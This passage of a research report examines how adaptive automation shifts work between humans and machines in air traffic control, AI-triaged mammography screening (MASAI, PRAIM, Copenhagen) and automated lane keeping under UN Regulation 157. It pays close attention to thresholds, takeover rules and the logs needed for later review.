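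In *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) explain why better electrodes alone would not solve this. Mental workload depends on skill, mood, motivation and tiredness as well as the task, and different measures of it often disagree. People may also give up when a task is impossible. Dehais and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control attention, fell once the task exceeded participants' capacity. A trigger based on the assumption that brain activity rises steadily with workload could misclassify this state as low workload.

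The average also introduces a delay. Suppose a controller's score jumps from 0.40 to 0.60 and stays there. The 30-second average takes 12 seconds to pass 0.48 and switch on the aids. If the score later drops back to 0.40, the aids stay on for another 18 seconds. A reviewer who reads the switching time as the moment the workload rose would place the rise about 12 seconds too late, roughly the length of a radio exchange.

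### Taking over from a distracted driver, or handing back

The same measurement can justify opposite changes. If a driver looks away from the road, the car could take over the steering because the driver isn't paying attention, or hand it back so that the driver has to. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, compared the two in a driving simulator. They found that handing back control was a common response to inattention in 2017 cars that steered under a driver's supervision.

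Thirty-one people drove at a constant 70 km/h along an empty road. Six times per drive, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel, while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. Each person drove under three conditions:

- Manual: the driver always steered.
- Backup: the driver steered, but the automation took over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds.
- Forced: the automation steered, but the driver had to take over after looking away for 1.5 seconds.

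In Backup and Forced, the change reversed after the driver had looked at the screen for about 4.5 seconds. The distances and workload ratings in the table are medians.

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
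| Self-rated workload | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Drivers who preferred this condition | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Over the whole drive, Forced looks best, because the automation was steering 76% of the time. The danger was in the remaining time, when control passed to a driver whose eyes and right hand were on a CD player. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 3.14 metres from the centre was mostly outside the lane. By the study's strict standard for significance, Forced differed from Backup on this measure but not from Manual. The equipment was part of the problem, because the steering wheel had no effect while the automation steered, and when control returned to the driver, the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's angle.

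A distraction trigger should therefore give the task to the driver or the automation, whichever can do it at that moment. The Backup condition did this only because its automation never failed. Drivers looked away more in Backup than in the other conditions, which would be dangerous with automation that sometimes needed their help.

A coloured bar on the dashboard showed drivers who was steering and turned yellow shortly before they regained control. Three drivers said they would rather change control themselves. When the eye tracker lost sight of a driver's eyes, the software counted this as looking away. For a few changes between the CD tasks, Cabrall and colleagues could not tell whether the tracker had failed or the driver had looked elsewhere, perhaps to test the system. A log should therefore record "no data" separately from "looking away", even if the software responds to both in the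 same way.

### When the automation misses a conflict

The operator may have to notice that automation has failed, whichever trigger switched it on. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students looked for conflicts in simulated air traffic, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Half had automation that highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and left the student to judge and act. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

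Students whose automation did more of the work took 12.1 seconds longer than students with highlighting to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed (d = 0.46, close to a medium effect), but they were not significantly less likely to resolve them. They were probably slower because they had less reason to look at the flight paths, which the students with highlighting had to keep comparing. However, the students with highlighting intervened more often when there was no conflict.

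The finding partly agrees with a combined analysis of 18 experiments that supports the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation helps until it fails. The analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, and correlated this ranking with people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work but −0.34 for returning to manual work after a failure, which only nine of the experiments measured.

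The decline was much steeper, at −0.90, where the comparison crossed from automation that analyses information to automation that helps choose or carry out an action. Griffiths and colleagues' two versions fall on either side of this boundary. The steeper figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it seems to come from only two experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that combined results of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. The results suggest that designers should expect slower recovery when automation acts by itself, but should not rely on a particular number of seconds.

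Aricò and colleagues' aids only supported analysis. A more ambitious system would take over actions when workload is high, which is when people may be worst at catching its mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and asked the students to rate their state, including workload and fatigue, from 1 to 10. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each point their fatigue did.

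A designer could build a trigger on such relationships only if they were stable, and so far they are not. An earlier study by the same team found no effect of workload. It also found that people responded more slowly after their trust in the automation rose, while in the 2025 study people with rising trust were more likely to catch a missed conflict. The first result is about speed and the second is about whether people acted at all, but a designer could reasonably have treated rising trust as a warning after the earlier study and as reassurance after the later one.

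### Proposed remedies for an unreliable trigger

Dehais and colleagues propose a graded response in which the system first shows people their measured state, then suggests that they delegate some work, then changes the display, and takes over only if none of these steps has worked. Aricò and colleagues' system changed the display without taking the first two steps.

CODA, a European research project on a digital assistant for controllers, has developed more detailed safeguards. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In Manual, the assistant only provides information. In Proactive-Light, it asks for approval before taking over a task. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. The assistant may handle only routine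 tasks, such as changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar, and never the task of keeping aircraft apart.

Three indices drive the changes: traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Each has a current and a predicted value of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), and the system calculates a weighted average of the two. If current traffic is medium, predicted traffic is high and both count equally, the traffic score is 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode, subject to several safeguards:

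- The system ignores the mental-state score if its confidence in the measurement is too low, and it can't then enter Proactive-Strong.
- The threshold for stepping up is higher than the one for stepping down. If these were 2.5 and 1.5, a score that slipped from 2.5 to 2.4 would change nothing.
- A score has to stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes.

These safeguards should stop the rapid switching that a single threshold can cause, although the minimum time adds to the delay. The log can also record which index crossed which threshold, so a reviewer can tell whether a change was caused by traffic, which radar records can confirm, or by an estimate of someone's mental state.

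According to the description accompanying the published rules, a high mental-state score supports more automation when traffic or task load is also high. But the formula takes the highest score, so a reliable mental-state score could raise the mode by itself in light traffic. A reviewer would need to know whether the software followed the description or the formula.

The response to poor data is also debatable. If confidence in the mental-state measurement drops, the system leaves Proactive-Strong, and the controller has to approve each takeover again. This cautiously limits the automation's authority, but a loose electrode during a traffic peak would give a busy controller more to do. Similarly, in the Forced condition of the driving experiment, losing view of the driver's eyes could return the steering to the driver.

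In three workshops, Veyrié and colleagues showed versions of the interface to eight experienced controllers in all. The two at the last workshop rejected a five-second veto as "much too short" and suggested ten or fifteen seconds. They also wanted to be able to reclaim a task at any time until the assistant had started it, and to see a symbol on the radar screen beside anything the assistant had changed. They wanted a simple fatigue warning, with details of their mental state only on request. This would keep the screen clear, but controllers would have to request the details of their mental state, one of the three reasons the allocation might change.

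### The 2025 trial in Madrid

This work came closest to an operational trial in a simulation that CODA ran in Madrid in March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that four controllers handled realistic traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. The prototype divided whole flights between the controller and the automation, which goes further than Aricò and colleagues' display changes. At the lower setting, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher setting, the system assigned selected flights to the automation without approval, and the controller could take them back.

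The controllers could see much more than the students in Toulouse. A yellow circle marked each flight the automation was handling. The interface could also show current and predicted traffic, task load and mental state, along with the reason the assistant had stepped in.

Bonelli reports better vigilance and awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload, the main thing such systems are meant to reduce, did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the automation was handling. EEG measured the controllers' current state reliably. Predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonable, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little.

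In an announcement, CODA nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. This may also reflect results from the project's smaller simulation, but Bonelli's account of the final trial is more specific and probably more reliable. According to the announcement, the work moved the system from technology readiness level 1 to level 2, on a scale where level 9 means proven in operation. A one-week trial with four controllers can show that such a system is workable, but not how often it would misjudge someone over months of shifts.

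The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funds European air traffic research, lists the international federation of controllers' associations among the project's partners, so the people who would use the system had a say in it. Another partner is BrainSigns, a company that several members of Aricò's team belonged to, so the newer results are not fully independent of the older ones.

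## Breast cancer screening: a risk score decides how many radiologists read each scan

Breast cancer screening programmes offer women a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, about every two years. In Europe two radiologists usually read each examination, a practice called double reading, and the programme recalls a woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Radiologists find nothing in nearly all examinations, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Some programmes therefore use AI to score each examination for cancer risk and send only the higher-scoring ones to a second radiologist.

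The brain-activity index in the Toulouse experiment also compared a score with a threshold, but the trainee controllers could see neither number. Radiologists can usually see the score and know the threshold.

### A simple rule and an opaque score

The best-tested version of this policy comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used a program called Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe its rule:

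| Score | Radiologists | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score and marks; a flag on roughly the top 1% of examinations |
| None, because the software failed | Two | No AI support |

Anyone who knows the score can check the allocation by comparing two numbers. The score itself is harder to check, because it comes from a deep learning model trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations. The marks show where the model found something suspicious, but a radiologist can't tell from them why an examination scored 10 instead of 9.

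Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They could bring more people into a difficult case by referring it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it. Under the rule, however, nobody could remove the second reader from an examination that scored 10.

The default in the last row of the table is sensible because a software failure slows the programme but does not remove the second reader. On the Cambrian Coast line, by contrast, the failed upload left trains without their speed restrictions.

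### What the threshold does to workload

Suppose a programme has N examinations and sends a share f of them to two radiologists. The number of readings is

2fN + (1 − f)N = N(1 + f),

compared with 2N under double reading. For 100,000 examinations:

| Share read twice (f) | Readings | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 200,000 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 150,000 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 130,000 | 35% |
| 0.10 | 110,000 | 45% |
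| 0 | 100,000 | 50% |

Each percentage point added to f adds 1,000 readings. The saving can't exceed half if a radiologist reads every examination, so a larger saving means that some examinations are not read by any radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation that cut human reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

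The formula fits MASAI's early results fairly well. The developers had calibrated Transpara to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 2,875 of the first 39,996 scored 10. Including another 306 that had no score, f is about 0.08, and the formula predicts 43,177 readings. The actual number was higher, at 46,345, mainly because the trial also counted readings at consensus meetings. The gap between 10% and 7% matters for planning because the number of examinations above a programme's chosen threshold depends on the women it screens.

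If the number of second readings is fixed, choosing which examinations get them affects how many cancers are found but not the workload. Lång and colleagues cite a combined analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or 44 per 100,000. A programme that chose 10% of examinations at random for double reading would miss about 40 of those 44 cancers. In MASAI's early results, 85% of the cancers found were in examinations with a risk score of 10. If the same were true of the cancers that only a second reader finds, a programme that double-read the examinations with that score would miss about seven. Both programmes would need 110,000 readings per 100,000 women.

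That condition is doubtful, because cancers that are hard for people to see may also get low scores. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, which used Norwegian data, 89.7% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, but only 44.6% of interval cancers had, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so a second reader could not have caught them all. But a programme has to wait for interval cancers to appear before it can measure what its threshold misses.

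### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

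| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

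Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and practically the same rate of false positives. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The policy therefore met the criterion narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

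Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. The purpose of screening is to find cancers early, but finding harmless ones leads to needless treatment. It is fairly encouraging that 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and that there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should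 help show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

It's also hard to tell which part of the policy helped, because MASAI changed the number of readers, showed them the score and marked suspicious areas all at once. Using fewer readers is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. A programme that copied only the threshold probably wouldn't get the same result.

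The trial used one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A much larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, has just begun in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Germany's PRAIM study keeps both radiologists

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. PRAIM's allocation rule differs from MASAI's in two ways.

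First, two radiologists read every examination, whatever the software found. The program, Vara MG, tagged 57% of examinations as normal. The 1.5% it rated most suspicious had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with no tag and 99 seconds on one in the safety net.

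Second, each radiologist chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. In the terms used for other systems, this made PRAIM's AI support adaptable, whereas MASAI's routing was adaptive.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations with AI and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because its zoom function was better. The researchers learned of this by talking to users and corrected for it using the stored tags and the readers' identities.

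The correction made a big difference. Without it, the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and a smaller advantage in cancers found (6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0). Eisemann and colleagues got results similar to their main analysis with several other methods. Even so, a result that depends this much on adjustment is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of the authors worked for Vara.

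Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the advantage in cancers found would have shrunk from 17.6% to 16.7%. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among those examinations.

### Copenhagen raises its threshold

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced Transpara on 18 November 2021. At first, one radiologist read examinations that scored 5 or less. On 3 May 2022, while the system was in use, the region raised this threshold to 7. Two radiologists read every examination above the threshold, according to Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*.

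It is not entirely clear who made the decision. University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* names Ilse Vejborg, the head of the screening programme, as responsible for introducing AI. The slides in Vejborg (2026), *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, give the date of the change but not who approved it.

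Vejborg's main evidence for the policy is a simulation on 114,421 screenings from 2014 and 2015. In the simulation, AI alone cleared examinations scoring below 5, and the very highest scores led directly to a recall. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for the radiologists, and false positives fell by a quarter. The region adopted a more cautious rule, in which a radiologist reads even the lowest-scoring examinations and no score triggers an automatic recall. But the simulation used a threshold of 5, so it supports the original threshold better than the new one.

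The table combines Lauritzen and colleagues' figures from before AI was used with the figures for each threshold in Hall's *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase* (2024).

| | Before AI | Limit of 5 | Limit of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.69% | 2.26% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.82% | 1.47% |
| Invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes | 76.7% | 85.5% | 70.2% |

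Across the two AI periods, radiologists read 33.1% of examinations twice. The formula gives a saving of 33.5%, which matches the region's actual saving. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of women, up from 0.70%.

The last row of the table is less welcome, because it shows that a larger share of invasive cancers had spread to the lymph nodes after the change. Lauritzen and colleagues point to small numbers and large variation from month to month. They may well be right, since 77.8% of invasive cancers in the two AI periods combined had not spread to the lymph nodes, close to the figure before AI. But the result still deserves attention, because a higher threshold could also have caused it by delaying diagnoses.

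Longer gaps between screenings may also explain part of the increase in detection. The pandemic and a shortage of radiologists had lengthened the median gap from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers longer to grow. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes an editorial's warning that 180 days of follow-up is too short to judge missed cancers. In February 2026, nearly four years after the change, Vejborg's slides still listed interval cancers as the next thing to examine.

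Decisions of this kind can be easier to trace. In September 2024, an advisory council in Skåne, the Swedish region where MASAI took place, published its reasoning on two possible policies in *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (Region Skåne, 2024). A reviewer can therefore see which body gave the advice, when and why. The council accepted AI together with one radiologist, although it rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality, and it cited new EU rules in calling for systematic follow-up. It restricted AI as the only first reader to research.

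### Does seeing the score sway the radiologist?

A radiologist who knows that an examination scored 2 may look less carefully, and one who sees a 10 may be too ready to recall the woman. In the military experiment on recommended pairings, wrong advice did the most damage when it came from the more reliable aid. A screening score that is nearly always right about healthy women could have a similar effect.

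MASAI's designers wanted some of this influence. They reasoned that radiologists who knew how likely cancer was would recall fewer healthy women when scores were low and miss fewer cancers when scores were high. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the influence had done no harm, but warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on AI over time.

Radiologists don't seem to defer automatically to high scores. Under MASAI's protocol, they were supposed to recall women in the flagged top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 189 of the first 490. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer. PRAIM showed its alert only after the radiologist had reached a decision, which should limit the alert's influence. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts.

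Low scores are harder to study, because a missed cancer isn't apparent at the time. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group, which could mean that the tag made them less watchful. But these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists had chosen which viewer to use. They also sent almost the same share of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which suggests that they were still checking the scans tagged normal.

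Copenhagen's radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-scoring examinations. RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) describes a case from the region that had a score of 2. The radiologist noticed that the tissue had changed since the previous mammogram, which the software could not take into account, and the woman had a 25-millimetre tumour. Radiologists can therefore find cancer despite a low score, but no study here compares readings of the same low-scoring examinations with the score shown and hidden. MASAI's interval-cancer results are reassuring about the policy as a whole, though a benefit at high scores could offset harm at low scores in the overall rate.

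### Tracing a later cancer

Suppose a woman in Copenhagen has a clear screening result on 4 May 2022 and learns 18 months later that she has breast cancer. The following record is invented but uses the region's real thresholds.

| Record | Entry | What a reviewer could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Kept, with those from the previous screening | Whether the cancer was visible |
| Software version | 1.7.1 | Which model produced the score |
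| Score | 7 | Which side of the threshold the examination fell on |
| Rule in force | One reader for scores of 7 or less, from 3 May 2022 | Whether single reading was allowed |
| Reader | R12 | Who read it, and whether R12 was entitled to read alone |
| Display | Score shown, no marks | What could have influenced R12 |
| Decision | Normal, 10:14 | What R12 concluded, and when |
| Cancer registry | Diagnosis in November 2023 | Which screening to go back to |

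The reviewer could conclude that the system followed its rule and that two days earlier a second radiologist would have read the same images. If the cancer is visible on them, both R12 and the new threshold may have contributed to the miss.

The rule has to be exact. Lauritzen and colleagues give the limit as 7 *or less*, but Hall writes "< 7", which would have sent this examination to two radiologists. Vejborg's slides give the first threshold as less than 36 on a scale that runs to 100. A log that contained only "threshold 36" or "threshold 5" would be easy to misread.

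The software version matters because an update can change the score the same images get. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian examinations. The older version gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5% that score. Copenhagen has since moved to a newer version, and Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. MASAI's researchers are keeping the mammograms so that they can run later versions on them and compare the results with the women's outcomes.

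A reviewer who has the images can also judge whether anyone should have spotted the cancer. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, collected the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and scored them with AI. Two radiologists then classified each mammogram as truly negative, showing minimal signs of cancer, or a miss, and checked whether the AI had marked the right place. Because such reviewers know that a cancer followed, they may find signs of it more obvious than the original reader could have.

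When only one radiologist reads an examination, there is no record of what a second would have seen. A programme could estimate this by sending a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second reader. With 100,000 examinations and f at 0.10, a 2% sample would add 1,800 readings. If the programme screened that many women each year, the sample would contain only about two cancers a year, at the rate in MASAI's single-read group of about one per 1,000 women. Several programmes would have to pool their samples, or one would have to wait many years, to learn much about what a second reader adds.

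## Automated driving: recording whether the car or the driver was in control

After a car crash, the dispute is over whether the driver or the car was in control in the last few seconds. That depends first on what kind of system the car has. With driver assistance, the car steers or controls its speed, but the driver is still driving and has to watch the road. With automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on.

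The car industry classifies driving automation on its own scale of six levels, from 0 to 5, which is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) explains that a level 2 system supports steering and speed together while the driver monitors continuously. A level 3 system handles all the driving within set conditions and calls the driver back when those conditions end. The two levels can feel much the same from the driver's seat, and one car may offer both.

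The United Nations has separate rules for driver assistance and automated lane keeping. A forum run by its Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the technical regulations that many countries use to approve new types of vehicle. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers driver assistance and has been in force since 22 September 2024. Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping.

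| | Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The driver, with help | The system |
| Who watches the road | The driver, permanently | The system, while the driver stays available |
| What happens at the system's limits | The driver must be ready to act at any moment | The system demands that the driver take over, and stops the car if nobody does |

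According to UNECE (2024), drivers under Regulation 171 "always remain responsible for vehicle control", so switching assistance on or off changes who performs a task but not who is responsible for it. Under Regulation 157, the whole driving task passes between the driver and the system, so the time of the switch matters much more.

### Switching on automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input. The original limit was 60 km/h, and systems that operate above that speed must be able to change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. Some details may have changed since then, because the Council of the European Union listed amendments to the regulation for the UN forum's June 2026 session.

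The system is off whenever the driver starts the car. It may come on only if the driver deliberately activates it and all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- The system has no fault that affects its safety or operation, and has passed its self-check.
- The data recorder is working.
- The weather, the road and other surroundings are suitable.
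- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

If any of them stops being true, the system must normally ask the driver to take over at once.

Including the recorder on this list is unusual and seems a very good idea. A car that can't record who is driving isn't allowed to drive itself, so a broken recorder changes the allocation by leaving the driving to the person. In the other cases, a broken recorder would leave a gap in the record that somebody discovered afterwards.

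While the system is on, a symbol with the letter "A" or the word "AUTO" stays lit, along with a second signal that the driver can see while looking ahead. Both signals disappear when the system turns off. Because this is easy to miss, the car must also make a sound, unless the driver has just heard one with the demand to take over.

### Taking the task back

The driver can override the system at any time, but different actions have different effects.

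| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Uses the off switch, for example with a double press | The system goes off, provided the driver has control of the steering |
| Turns the wheel with enough force for long enough | The system goes off |
| Brakes harder than the system, or overrides it with the accelerator, while holding the wheel | The system goes off |
| Brakes or accelerates without holding the wheel | The system stays on and demands that the driver take over |
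| Switches on the indicator | The system stays on and demands that the driver take over |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a demand, while attentive | The system goes off |

The pedals make it harder to say who is in control, because a driver can press one while leaving the steering to the car. Regulation 157 allows this only briefly. Any deliberate press starts a demand that the driver take over, which ends with either the driver in full control or the car at a standstill. The accelerator also has less authority than the brake. It *may* override the system's control of speed, but it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements, such as keeping a safe distance.

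Under Regulation 157, the force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the car determines from the direction of the driver's gaze or head. A driver who is looking away needs more force to take over, whereas in the simulator experiment with the CD player, steering returned to drivers because they were looking away. The regulation also allows the system to weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a startled pull on the wheel.

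When the system switches off, the car must not switch automatically to a lesser form of continuous assistance, such as lane centring. It may gradually withdraw its steering support, and emergency braking stays available. This rule removes a likely source of mode confusion, because a driver who has just taken over doesn't have to work out which driving tasks the car is still performing.

### When nobody responds

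A demand for the driver to take over begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Films or other entertainment on the car's own screens stop immediately. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration, unless the car is stationary. If the driver still hasn't taken over ten seconds after the demand, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

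The car should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on, and stop in the safest place it can reach. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

At a constant 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. At 60 km/h, it covers about 167 metres and then 35. The system may slow the car during the demand, so the real distances could be shorter, but it must still be able to drive competently for some time after issuing the demand.

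The system may take even longer to detect that a driver needs waking. It counts a driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a conscious head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the demand begins. If a driver fell asleep immediately after showing both signs, and each stage lasted as long as the rules allow, the stop would begin no sooner than 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds later. By then, a car at 130 km/h would have travelled almost 2 kilometres. This delay is tolerable only because the system is supposed to be driving the whole time. If a driver fell asleep while using only driver assistance, nobody would be watching the road.

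### What the car has to record

Regulation 157 requires a data storage system for automated driving, whose purpose is to establish how the driver and the system interacted. It must store an entry for each of these events:

- activation of the system;
- deactivation, and whether the cause was the off switch, the steering, the accelerator or the brake;
- a demand to take over, and whether the cause was a planned event, an unplanned one, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or open belt, a system failure, the brake, the accelerator or the indicator;
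- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle;
- a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the event data recorder, a separate device that stores information such as speed around the time of a crash;
- the start, end or abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of a deliberate move across a lane marking to pass an obstacle.

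Some entries for lane changes and crossed markings are required only if a collision, an override or a similar event follows within seconds. Each entry contains the event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to the nearest second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

This log resembles the one for the leaking pipe, since most entries give both a change and its trigger. Trains record their mode again every few seconds, but cars record only events, so if an entry is lost, the log could show the wrong party in control for the rest of the journey. The regulation partly guards against this by requiring that, if no event occurred in the 30 seconds before a crash, the last activation or deactivation of that trip can still be retrieved with the crash data.

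None of the four listed causes of deactivation covers the most obvious response to a demand to take over, in which the driver switches the system off by taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road. Forcing the steering and pressing the off switch are different actions. The list is a minimum, so manufacturers can add a fifth cause. They probably should, because otherwise the log may record a calm takeover as the driver forcing the steering.

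The following record is invented.

| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17:05:12 | Activation | – |
| 17:31:40 | Demand to take over | Unplanned event |
| 17:31:47 | Deactivation | Override on steering control |
| 17:31:49 | Collision detected | – |

The record shows that the driver was in control when the car crashed, but had been for only about two seconds. Before that, the system had been driving for more than 26 minutes, and it did not issue a takeover demand until nine seconds before the crash. Each recorded time may be off by up to a second, so the driver could have been in control for anywhere from almost no time to four seconds. That difference could determine whether the driver had any chance to avoid the collision.

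A court would miss most of this if it asked only who was driving at the moment of impact. The entries don't show what the unplanned event was, or whether the system should have recognised it sooner.

### How long the record lasts

Regulation 157 sets no fixed period for keeping the data. It leaves this to national and regional law, and requires only that a full memory overwrite its oldest entries first. According to a footnote, the working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 time-stamped entries to match about six months of use, or nearly 14 entries a day. A commuter who switches the system on and off many times in heavy traffic could fill the memory sooner.

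The rules on reading the data are firmer. The entries must survive a serious crash and be retrievable without the car's main power supply. They must be protected against erasure and readable through the standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions for reading them. Local law still determines who may read them.

### The rules approved in June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of automation on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles with no driver controls. The new rules rely less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's evidence of safety and on monitoring once the system is in use. The system must drive at least as well as a competent person, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

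The new rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. The first text is a global technical regulation. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, supported it and three countries abstained. The second is UN Regulation 185. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

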